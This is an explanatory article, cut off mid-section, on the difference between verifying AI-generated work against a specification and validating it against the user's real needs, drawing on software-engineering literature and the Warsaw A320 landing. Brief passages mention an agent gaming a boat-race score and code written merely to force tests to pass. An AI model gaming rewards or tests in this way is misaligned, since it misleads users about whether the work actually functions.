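# Checking whether AI-generated work serves the user's intent

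## How does correct work differ from work that serves its purpose?

People who commission a piece of work can judge it by whether it matches a written description of what it has to do, or by whether it does what they needed. Engineers call the first *verification* and the second *validation*. The distinction comes from systems and software engineering. It now matters to anyone who uses artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems write computer programs, mathematical proofs and professional documents, and some of this work passes every check without doing what the user needed.

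Pezzè and Young (2008) distinguish verification from validation in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of their textbook on software testing. Verification checks whether an implementation is consistent with its specification, which is a statement about one proposed solution to a problem. It therefore always compares two descriptions, one of which may be program code. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with people's actual needs. Pezzè and Young call a system "dependable" if it is consistent with its specification and "useful" if it meets its actual goals. A system can be dependable without being useful, because the proposed solution may be a poor one and because the people who write specifications make mistakes.

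Here, a "specification" is any document that later work is checked against. A detailed design, for example, is checked against the overall design and then serves as the specification for the code. A project can verify every step this way and still deliver the wrong thing if nobody compared the first specification with what the user needed.

The best-known wording of this distinction comes from Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American company TRW. Validation is the question "am I building the right product?" and verification is the question "am I building the product right?" The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits this wording to an article Boehm published in 1984. He had already written about the subject in a conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979). Other writers often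 replace "am I" with "are we", and NASA, the American space agency, draws the same contrast in its software handbook.

Boehm (1979) explained the thinking behind the two questions more plainly in *Software Engineering*, a survey of the field from the same period. He argued that engineers who turn "an arbitrary set of specifications" into a correct program have not done their whole duty. They must also help develop a suitable specification and make sure the result is useful to people. The programmers on one order-processing project did exemplary structured programming but spent too little effort deciding what the whole system was for. The result was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced. Owners of some medical information systems scrapped them because they were so far from what doctors would accept. Boehm gave no figures with these cases, so they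 show that well-built software can be useless but not how often it is.

Not everyone uses "verification" and "validation" as Boehm did. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that the terminology is "often confusing and conflicting". Even the module's own glossary defines validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, which Pezzè and Young would call verification wherever "requirements" means a document. It also defines "correctness" both as freedom from faults and as the extent to which software meets users' expectations. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's flight software, traces verification to the Latin for truth and validation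 to the Latin for being worth something, but notes that practitioners no longer try to keep the activities apart. Armstrong (2011) made a similar complaint in a talk to systems engineers, *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*. "Validation" also has other meanings in computing. A web form "validates" a date by checking its format, and in machine learning a "validation set" is data that developers hold back to compare versions of a model.

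From here on, verification means checking that work matches its specification, and validation means checking that work meets the need behind it, in the setting where people will use it. Work has *local correctness* if it passes the checks attached to it, such as its tests, a compiler or a proof checker.

### A reminder tool for a clinic

An invented example introduces the rest of the vocabulary. Patients miss one in six appointments at a clinic, and its manager asks an AI system for a tool that reduces missed appointments. The system first writes a specification. The tool must send one text message 48 hours before each appointment, with the date, time and address, to the number in the "primary phone" field of the patient's record. It must send nothing for a cancelled appointment. The system then writes the program and forty tests, and the program passes them all.

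The clinic starts using the tool, but missed appointments hardly fall. Receptionists filled in the primary phone field when each patient registered, often years ago, and many of the entries are landlines or numbers patients no longer have. When a patient gives a new mobile number, the receptionist enters it in the next free field. Many patients therefore never see a message, even though the program sends every one on time to the number in the field the specification names.

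A test runs the work on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Testers call whatever determines the correct result the *test oracle*. It may be a stored answer, a second program or a person. One of the clinic's forty tests sets up an imaginary patient with an appointment at ten on Thursday and checks that the program hands over a single message at ten on Tuesday. The oracle in this test is a line of code that subtracts 48 hours from the appointment time.

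Nobody can write a test for a vague requirement. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) contrasts "real-time response to status queries", which is untestable, with a version that allows 2 seconds, 10 seconds or 2 minutes depending on the type of query. "Reduce missed appointments" is also untestable until someone adds a number and a period. The clinic might agree to accept the tool only if patients miss no more than one appointment in ten over a three-month trial. That condition would be an *acceptance criterion*, and the trial would be an *acceptance test*, for which engineers have established procedures. The agreement should include the *stakeholders*, meaning everyone whose needs the tool must meet. These include receptionists and patients, although neither wrote the request.

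A *false acceptance* occurs when a check passes work that does not meet the need, as the forty tests did. A *false rejection* is the opposite error, in which a check fails work that does meet the need. Pezzè and Young similarly call a verification technique optimistic if it may accept programs that lack the property being checked, and pessimistic if it may reject programs that have it. But they judge a technique against that property rather than the need, so the clinic's tests could be flawless by their measure and still pass a tool that does not help the clinic.

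With two checks, and two possible results for each, there are four combinations. Four versions of the clinic's tool fill them in.

| Version of the tool | Does it match its specification? | Does it meet the clinic's need? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the number in the primary phone field | Yes | No: many patients never see a message |
| Has a coding slip and texts the last number in the record | No | Yes: the last number is usually the current mobile |
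| Follows a revised specification: text the newest mobile number, and list patients without one for a phone call | Yes | Yes |
| Swaps day and month in the message | No | No: patients who do see it come on the wrong day |

People tend to forget cases like the version with the coding slip, where incorrect code serves its purpose. A test record with two phone numbers makes the test fail, and a programmer who trusts the tests repairs the code, so messages go unseen again. It would be better to correct the specification, because the failed test revealed a fact about the clinic's records that the specification's author didn't know. Leaving the slip alone would also be a mistake. Nobody chose or examined that behaviour, the last number in some records will belong to a neighbour or a former spouse, and the next person to tidy the code will have no reason to preserve the behaviour.

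Pezzè and Young describe a similar real case. Programmers who let many users change shared data at once often impose two-phase locking, a rule about when a program may lock and release each item. They do this because any program that follows the rule keeps the data consistent. Some programs break the rule and keep the data consistent anyway, "by design or dumb luck". A check for the rule rejects these programs, and most engineers accept that because the rule is much easier to check than consistency itself.

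Pezzè and Young point out that a technique that errs only by rejecting correct work often reports many false errors along with a few real ones, and that a person cannot cope with a long list of mostly false alarms. Making checks stricter is therefore not a general solution to false acceptance.

### What a passed check proves

The clinic's tests replace the telephone network with a stand-in that records whatever the program hands over, as is usual for such tests. A pass therefore shows that, for the inputs in the tests, the program handed over the right message at the right time with the number from the right field. The tests don't check whether the network delivered the message, whether the patient read it, or whether the patient then came.

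There is a gap between the tests and the specification, and another between the specification and the need. Engineers have worked hard on the first gap, but it is still wide. Pezzè and Young give the example of a function that only adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each. It has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, so any practical set of tests covers only a sample. (Pezzè and Young put the time at 30,000 years because they round 2<sup>64</sup> up to 10<sup>21</sup>.)

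A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and for some programs it can show that the program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification meets the need. Collofello reports testing theorist William Howden's view that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another. A proof about the clinic's program would show that it texts the number in the primary phone field for every possible patient record. Four thousand more tests drawn from the same specification would support the same conclusion with less certainty.

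Reviewing the specification before anyone wrote code would have helped. Pezzè and Young apply validation at both ends of a project, to the specification and to the finished system, and a receptionist who read the clinic's specification could have objected to the primary phone field in a minute. In the 1983 paper, Boehm used project data from TRW and IBM to argue that on large projects, mistakes in requirements and design, such as this one, outnumber mistakes in coding, and that a correction costs far more the later it is made.

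Even if the clinic tried to write its real need into the specification, verification would not be enough. The acceptance criterion of one missed appointment in ten captures part of that need. But a tool could also meet it by cancelling the booking of every patient who fails to answer a message, which would take appointments away from the patients whom the messages never reach. The manager would object and could add a clause to forbid this, but other unwelcome ways to reach the number would remain. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter that works from an international standard for safety-related software, accepts that the idea of what software is intended to do is informal and must stay partly so, and that engineers capture it in a specification as far as they can. Pezzè and Young likewise hold that validation necessarily involves human judgment, with room for misunderstanding and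 disagreement.

Verification still matters because a disappointing trial is evidence about the idea only if the program has been verified. If missed appointments stay high and nobody has verified the reminder program, the clinic cannot tell whether text reminders are a bad idea or the messages gave the wrong date.

### Why AI generation sharpens the problem

Organisations were buying software that was correct but useless long before AI could write any. AI changes the problem partly by increasing the amount of work to check. In 1983, Boehm complained of reviews in which people received a huge stack of paper at nine in the morning and had to find every problem in it by half past five. He wanted them to have the documents a week to a month ahead. An AI system can produce a stack like that for each request, many times a day. People who cannot read the work rely on automated checks, nearly all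 of which are verification. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI-written code passes its tests but fails human review.

AI generation also lets the same system produce both the work and its checks. The clinic's AI system wrote the specification, the program and the tests, all on the assumption that the primary phone field holds a working mobile number. Every imaginary patient in the tests has one. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that the program serves its purpose, because it would pass whether or not the assumption was true.

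Builders of critical software have faced a version of this difficulty with human checkers. The National Academies committee held that a checking team has technical independence only if it forms its own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers. It also wanted extra tests of any tools the two teams share, in case a shared tool masks errors. It warned that a team working among the developers risks "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". The committee was concerned with peer pressure and company culture as much as shared assumptions, so its conclusions apply only partly to AI systems. It also reported a drawback of separating checkers from developers, citing the US Air Force. Findings arrive later when the checkers are further from the daily work.

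The committee's point about understanding the problem is the one that applies to the clinic. Someone who started by opening fifty real patient records would have found the landlines. The tool would have passed forty new tests written from the same specification, whether a second AI system or a human tester wrote them.

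## How do engineers establish that a system meets its users' needs?

A receptionist could have corrected the clinic's specification in a minute, but nobody asked one to read it. Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and large software systems try to make sure such checks happen. They plan to compare the work with users' needs at several points in a project, decide who will do it, and keep the results.

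### The V-model

Textbooks usually draw this plan as a letter V. Engineers at the American company Hughes Aircraft drew an early version in about 1982 for a bid on an air traffic control system, and engineers in Germany and the United States developed the model separately later that decade. The left side runs down from what stakeholders need, through requirements and an overall design, to a description of each part. People build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side as they join the parts into a complete system and put it to use. At each level, engineers compare what they have built with the description at the same height on the left.

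For the clinic's reminder tool, the levels would look like this.

| What someone writes on the way down | What someone checks on the way up | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Need: patients miss fewer appointments | In use: do patients miss fewer appointments once the clinic relies on the tool? | Validation |
| Requirements: the tool texts each patient 48 hours ahead | Whole tool: does it send the right messages for a full day of appointments? | Verification |
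| Design: one part reads the appointment book, one picks the phone number, one sends the message | Joined parts: does the number arrive in a form the sending part accepts? | Verification |
| Parts: the number-picking part returns the primary phone field | Single part: does it return that field? | Verification |

Only the top row concerns what users need, and engineers reach its right-hand side last. A mistake in the requirements can therefore go undetected for almost the whole project, while every check below the top row passes.

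For this reason, engineers also check the requirements before they build anything. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a talk to systems engineers, applied both verification and validation to requirements. Verifying requirements means checking their basic quality, such as whether they are complete. Validating them means checking whether they properly represent what the customer needs. The clinic's specification was clear and easy to test, so it would have done well on verification but failed validation.

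A clear requirement can also be dangerous. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a car whose handbrake releases itself when the driver wants to set off. The program can't sense what the driver wants, so the engineers require it to release the handbrake when the engine speed rises. But van Lamsweerde notes that the engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a driver who parks on a hill and turns on the air conditioning releases the handbrake. Tests against the requirement would never reveal the problem, because the program meets the requirement. To find it, someone has to think of the air conditioner, which seems to have nothing to do with the handbrake.

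Engineers can start checking whether a system meets its users' needs before it is built. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of its Systems Engineering Handbook, lists calculation, simulation and demonstrations with mock-ups as methods. For example, if pilots must be able to read the controls in low light, a pilot can try some flight tasks in a dim mock-up of the cockpit. NASA also recommends writing an early "concept of operations", which describes how people will use the system, and refining it as the design develops.

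NASA validates each product from the lowest level up, against what stakeholders expect at that level, although the V-model makes validation look like a single event at the end. Validation is still needed after delivery. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, includes a check after development with the question "Do we still have the right system?"

### What standards and regulators require

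Standards bodies broadly agree on how to check that a system meets people's needs, but they differ on whose needs to consider. NASA defines verification as objective evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product works as customers and users expect in the intended environment. NASA wants the future operators to validate the product whenever possible. Participants should also match the real operators in size, skills, training, clothing and tools, since a switch that works for a bare hand may not work for a gloved one.

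ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines verification and validation in nearly the same words. Both mean confirming, with objective evidence, that something fulfils requirements. In verification these are the specified requirements, and in validation they are the requirements for a particular intended use. A project-management guide adopted by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines validation more broadly, as assurance that a product meets the needs of the customer "and other identified stakeholders". The difference matters because whoever writes down the intended use can leave people out. For example, an intended use of "reminding patients of appointments" omits the receptionists who must keep the phone numbers current.

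Usage also varies between industries. Under DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, engineers *validate* requirements and *verify* the finished product. Someone who says they "validated" a system may therefore mean only that they checked its requirements.

US law requires manufacturers to validate the design of many medical devices. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of training slides by Joseph Tartal of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cites an FDA study of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The study concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of those recalls. The FDA made this judgement in hindsight, but it helps explain why the agency added design controls to its rules in 1997.

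A new version of the rule took effect on 2 February 2026. Many guides still quote the old design section, 820.30, which is now empty in the government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). Makers of medium- and high-risk devices, and of any device "automated with computer software", must instead follow the design clause of ISO 13485, an international standard for medical devices. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a list of frequently asked questions, describes the new requirements, taken as a whole, as "substantially similar" to the old ones.

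Tartal illustrates the design clause with a hypothetical device that has to be "portable". The company defines this as weighing 3 pounds, give or take 1 pound. During a design review, the team learns that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device at sea along with other equipment, so it adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag. To verify the design, the team confirms that the device fits into actual bags. To validate it, the company puts production units into bags that Coast Guard crews use at several locations, and the crews report that they hardly notice the weight and that having the device at hand is important. If the company later decides that the device should fit into a life-vest pocket instead, it must verify and validate the design again.

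Under the rule, companies must plan validation in advance, including the acceptance criteria and statistical methods. They must use units representative of the real product and finish before release. A scale could have confirmed the 3-pound weight on the first day, but only the crews could say whether it was too heavy.

### Why a correct program can fail

These definitions require engineers to compare a product with a need, but they do not explain why meeting a specification should satisfy that need. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked this out in the 1990s. Their best-known joint paper is *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave summarises its message as "the environment is not the most important thing" for requirements but "the only thing". They use "environment" to mean the part of the world where the machine will work and where people will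 judge its effects.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the idea with a lift. Passengers want the lift to come to their floor and stop there. The program can't move the lift itself. It can only control a motor and read sensors in the shaft, so it relies on facts about the equipment:

- If the motor is on and set to "up", the lift starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The sensor at each floor is on while the lift is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
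- If the motor goes off while the lift is rising, the lift travels another 8 inches and halts.

The program turns on the motor, waits for the sensor and turns the motor off. The sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, so the lift stops a quarter of an inch below it, which is close enough. If the brake wears and the lift travels 10 inches after the motor stops instead of the usual 8, it will halt 1.75 inches above the floor, and people will trip. The program still meets its specification, but one of the facts it relied on is no longer true.

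Jackson writes the general argument as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left. *R* is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the environment. *E* is a set of assertions about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. *S* is the specification, which covers only the events and states that the machine shares with the environment, such as the motor switch and the sensors. Verification checks that the machine satisfies *S*. To conclude that the customer will get *R*, one also needs *E* to be true and the deduction to be sound.

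Jackson insists that *R* must follow from *E* and *S* with no other knowledge of the environment. If the deduction depends on something everyone takes for granted, somebody has to add it to *E*, where people who know the environment can challenge it. At the clinic, *S* was to text the number in the primary phone field 48 hours ahead, and *R* was that the patient learns of the appointment in time. To get from *S* to *R*, the clinic must assume that the field contains a current mobile number, that the network delivers the message and that the patient reads it. To get from *R* to fewer missed appointments, the clinic must also assume that patients miss appointments because they forget, not because they can't get time off work.

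Some assumptions are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes between laws of nature, hypotheses that may stop being true, and *expectations* about what people will do. A program can't make a receptionist put new numbers in the right field, so the clinic would need training or a written procedure. Jackson adds that *E* must describe the environment after the machine arrives, which can be hard to predict because people change their habits. Patients who get reminders may stop writing appointments down, and then a day when the messages fail will be worse than any day before the clinic had the tool.

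Vague words can also hide a false assumption. Jackson gives the example of a control panel that contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant by indicating that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had stated exactly what "valve shut" referred to.

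### The Warsaw landing

Jackson's reverse-thrust example is popular with teachers of software engineering. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards, and it can be disastrous in flight. A simple version of the example has four statements:

- Requirement: reverse thrust is available if, and only if, the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification: reverse thrust is available if, and only if, the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
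- Assumption about the sensors: they send pulses if, and only if, the wheels are turning.
- Assumption about the wheels: they turn if, and only if, the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The requirement follows from the other three statements. But on a wet runway the tyres can aquaplane, riding on a film of water without turning. The assumption about the wheels is then false, and even a correct program prevents the pilots from using reverse thrust when they need it.

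People often describe the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a real case of this. It was a real case of a false assumption, but the details were different. The official investigation, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions under which each braking device on the Airbus A320 would work:

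- Reverse thrust needed weight on both main landing gear legs, enough to compress the shock absorber in each. That took at least 6,300 kilograms per leg.
- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, needed either weight on both legs or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both legs to exceed a speed that the brake computer calculated.

Reverse thrust therefore did not depend on the wheels turning at all.

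Air traffic controllers had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. A storm front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left landing gear came down properly nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reverse thrust were locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds to work. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died.

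In Jackson's terms, the designers had assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon either press down on both legs or spin the wheels on both, but for nine seconds this one did neither. The investigators thought that aquaplaning probably affected the aircraft from the start of its run along the runway, so the wet surface mattered for both the brakes and the wheel-speed condition on the spoilers. Reverse thrust could not operate until the left leg was pressed down. The investigators found the aircraft in working order, and the spoilers and reversers operated once their conditions were met, so testing the system against those conditions would not have exposed the problem.

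The Warsaw commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions, and listed the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual as further influences. It said the pilots could have seen the tailwind on their instruments and should have abandoned the landing while they still could. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the designers had an expectation about how pilots would land, and this crew did not meet it.

But without the lock, the aircraft might have stopped on the runway. After the left leg touched down, the aircraft slowed by about 2.1 metres per second every second. When the right leg touched down, it had 2,030 metres of runway left and would have needed about 1,800 metres to stop at that rate. This is a rough calculation, and 200 metres is a small margin on a wet runway. The commission recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. An override has its own risk, since the lock is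 there to stop anyone from deploying these devices in the air.

### Acceptance testing

Acceptance testing lets stakeholders look for false assumptions before they depend on the system. In a *user acceptance test*, future users try the finished system on their ordinary work. A clinic's receptionists, for example, might book, move and cancel a day of appointments using copies of real patient records. The test is most useful if the receptionists choose the cases themselves, including awkward ones. If the developers supply a script based on the specification, the receptionists will mostly repeat the developers' tests.

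Users and developers can agree on examples in advance by writing them as *Given/When/Then* scenarios. "Given" describes the starting situation, "When" an event, and "Then" the result that the users want. A scenario for the clinic could be: "Given a patient with an old landline in the primary phone field and a mobile number in the next field, when the appointment is 48 hours away, then the tool texts the mobile." A receptionist can read and correct this, and a programmer can turn it into an automated test. But the format doesn't help people think of the right scenarios.

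In *contractual acceptance*, the buyer and supplier list acceptance criteria in a contract, and the buyer must usually pay once the product meets them. Both sides therefore want criteria that leave little to argue about, so they tend to choose things that are easy to measure. If the contract required the reminder tool to send 99.9% of messages on time, the clinic would have to pay for a tool that did so. An acceptance test like this is verification, with the contract as the specification.

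In an *operational trial*, people use the system for real work over a limited period, as in the clinic's proposed three-month trial. This gives the most direct evidence of whether the system meets the need, but it is slow, and failures affect real patients. The clinic could reduce the danger by starting with one doctor's appointments and having a receptionist phone those patients as well. But the calls themselves might bring the patients in, so the clinic would eventually have to stop calling to find out whether the tool works.

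When NASA has only one product to deliver, validating it normally completes its acceptance testing. When there are several, NASA validates the first and uses acceptance tests for the rest. The value of those later tests depends on how good the original validation was and on the product and its users staying much the same. After a change, engineers often do *regression testing*, which means rerunning earlier acceptance tests to see whether the change broke anything.

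*Traceability* connects all of these checks to the users' needs. Engineers keep a table that links each need to the requirements that serve it, the parts of the design that implement them and the tests that check them. They can read the table from the needs to find any that no test covers, or from the design to find any features that nobody asked for.

A complete table can still be misleading, because a link shows only that somebody thought a test was relevant. For example, all forty of the clinic's tests would trace to "reduce missed appointments". Adding Jackson's environment assertions to the table and giving each one its own check would help. The assertion "The primary phone field contains a current mobile number" would then need evidence from real patient records.

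### Who should do the checking

Developers are badly placed to check their own assumptions and have deadlines to meet, so on critical projects a separate team carries out *independent verification and validation*. The standard on the subject, IEEE 1012, describes three forms of independence. One is the technical independence that the National Academies committee wanted. Managerial independence means that the checkers decide what to examine and do not report to the project's manager. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they can't cut it to end an awkward investigation.

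Being independent of the developers does not teach a team what users need. An outside team that checked the A320's braking logic against the written conditions would have approved the logic. To question the conditions themselves, the team would have needed to learn from pilots or flight records how aircraft land in bad weather. This is a good reason to involve operators in validation, as NASA does, even though they may know nothing about software. An independent team can make sure that the operators' objections reach someone with the authority to delay delivery.

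### Where the practice falls short

The V-model works best when people can say what they need at the start, and often they can't. Tartal's imaginary company learned about the emergency bag only when a review turned up new users. Real users may not notice what is missing until they have a product in front of them. NASA acknowledges that some systems pass verification and then fail validation, which leads to delay, expensive rework, compromises with stakeholders and, in some cases, cancellation. NASA advises talking to stakeholders often and validating early and repeatedly.

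Many software teams go further and show users a rough version within days or weeks. The clinic's AI system could have listed the messages it planned to send the next day, and a receptionist would have spotted the landlines. Early versions also have drawbacks, because the requirements keep changing, which makes a fixed-price contract difficult, and users can comment only on what the version in front of them does. The receptionist could not have learned from the list whether patients would read the messages.

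Approval can also become a formality. A manager who receives a long specification on the day of a deadline has a strong incentive to sign it, since refusing will delay the project and reading it properly will take days. Jackson notes that people call formal acceptance by a steering committee a "requirement", but he leaves it out of his analysis, which deals with conditions in the environment. A signature shows that the committee agreed, but a record of which cases the approvers tried, who tried them and what they objected to would be more informative.

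## What counts as the user's intent, and when should an AI system ask?

An engineer who follows these procedures can interview stakeholders for weeks before anyone builds anything, while an AI system often gets one sentence from the user. It has to work out what else the user wants from that sentence, any files it can read, and its training on similar work.

*The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software*, a developer's blog post, describes a typical case. The developer asked a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code over many steps, to build a password reset for a web application. In about five minutes the agent produced the web pages, the email and the code that creates and checks the links. But the same link could be used to reset the password more than once. Emails stay in inboxes for years, so anyone who came across an old reset message might be able to take over the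 account.

The developer did not mention in the request that a link should work only once, because they thought it was obvious. Every path a person would click through by hand worked, so a demonstration would not have revealed the problem.

### What a request leaves out

A request has several layers, and work can satisfy one of them while failing another.

| Layer | In the password-reset example | Where an AI system might find it |
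|---|---|---|
| Literal request | Add a password reset | The user's words |
| Goal behind the request | People who forget their passwords get back into their accounts, and nobody else does | The purpose of the application, or a question to the user |
| Unstated standards | Each link works once and soon expires, and the old password stops working | Normal practice in the trade, and the rest of the project's code |
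| User's wider interests | The developer keeps customers' trust and can maintain the code later | What the user has said about their situation |

*Stated intent* is what the user has said they want, in a request, a brief or project documents. *Governing intent* is the purpose of the whole project, and people ultimately judge each piece of work by it. The reusable link was consistent with the developer's stated intent but worked against the governing intent, which included keeping strangers out of accounts.

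People leave out standards for different reasons. An experienced programmer may think it too obvious to mention that the link should work only once, while a shop owner who asks for the same feature may not know that a reusable link is a problem. The agent should make the link single-use for both of them, because almost any competent programmer would.

Other gaps have no standard answer. One competent programmer might let a link stay valid for fifteen minutes and another for a day, depending on how quickly customers read their email. Programming knowledge narrows the choice but does not settle it, so the agent has a reason to ask.

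Programmers have never worked from complete written specifications. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, points out that a programmer who uses someone else's code library usually relies on a short description, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions about how the library behaves. A coding agent has to make similar assumptions about what the programmer wants. The essay also warns that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

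The developer with the faulty link found an easier remedy. Before the agent wrote any code, the developer wrote down a few behaviours that a user could observe. One was that the link must not work a second time. The agent's program failed that test, the developer's tool returned the failure to the agent, and the next version passed. The whole cycle took about twenty minutes. But the developer had also written that the application would show a login form after a reset, and it didn't. The developer attributed this to a gap in the specification rather than a bug in the application. This is one person's experience with a commercial testing tool, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

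### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

Philosophers draw finer distinctions about intent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares six views of what an AI system should be aligned with. He had much more powerful systems in mind, but his distinctions are useful for ordinary work too.

A system aligned with *instructions* does what the user tells it to do. Gabriel illustrates the risk with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

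A system aligned with *expressed intentions* does what the user meant. To do this, it must understand language well, including the customs that give words their implied meaning. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this, but he notes that people can intend things that are misinformed, irrational or harmful. Intentions also have gaps because, in an idea Gabriel borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, they belong to partial plans that people fill in as they go. If the shop owner has never thought about reusing a link, she has no intention about it for the agent to discover.

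*Revealed preferences* are those a person shows through behaviour. An agent could infer them from the changes a developer accepts, but many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. A developer who approves every change within two seconds may trust the agent, be busy or not understand the code. Gabriel adds that behaviour says little about rare situations such as emergencies, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

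*Informed preferences* are what a person would want if they were rational and had the relevant facts. This idea fits the reset link best. If the shop owner learns that a stranger with an old email could get into a customer's account, they will want the link to work only once. An assessor can apply the idea by explaining to the user what the work does and what its consequences are, then recording whether the user accepts it. Gabriel objects that a rational, well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. He also points out that somebody has to correct the preferences people actually show, and that the correction is open to dispute.

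A system could instead serve the user's *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, security and education. This would stop it from helping people harm themselves. But Gabriel observes that stealing may be in someone's interest even if they have no right to steal. His last candidate is *values*, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society. He prefers principles that combine several of these aims, such as letting people direct the system freely unless the result harms somebody else.

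For most requests for work, the user's expressed intentions and informed preferences matter most, within the limits set by other people's interests. The user's long-term interests matter less. A developer who wants a quick fix might be better off learning to write the code, but an agent that gave a lesson instead of the fix would have failed at the job.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to infer

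The companies that train AI models have had to take a position on these questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Its lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, list five things for a model to consider when someone gives it a task:

- *Immediate desires* are what the person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content.
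- *Final goals* are the motives behind the request. A model that is fixing one bug should point out any others it notices, but not necessarily fix them.
- *Background desiderata* are standards that the person might not mention even if asked, such as staying in the same programming language.
- *Autonomy* means the person's right to make their own decisions. A model can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.
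- *Wellbeing* means the user's long-term flourishing, which a model should consider without being paternalistic.

The reset link would come under background desiderata. Askell and Carlsmith also discuss a user who asks a model to edit code "so the tests don't fail". The model should infer that the user wants working code, unless the user has indicated otherwise. If it can't find a good general solution, it should tell the user and not write code that merely forces those tests to pass. But they add that a model should not make too many assumptions about "what the user 'really' wants", and that it "should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity".

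OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision has five core values and that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

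The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on intent in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to the Spec, a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails people in cases they did not fully anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

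Both companies therefore reject literal obedience, but they also warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and both put the word in quotation marks. In Gabriel's terms, they want models to use informed preferences as a guide and leave the decision with the user. Anthropic names the user's wellbeing as a separate consideration, while the OpenAI passage concentrates on helping users reflect. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

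Neither document is evidence of what models do. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully meet the revised Spec. An assessor can use the documents to decide what to look for, but still has to examine the models' actual behaviour.

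### When people want different things

So far we have considered only one user, with one set of wishes. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to make the same simplification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or find ways to include other people's preferences, goals and wellbeing.

Suppose a programmer is tired of requesting a new password reset link for every test and tells a coding agent to make the links reusable. A security policy in the project's files requires single-use links. Account holders want to get back in easily and keep strangers out, but they aren't part of the conversation.

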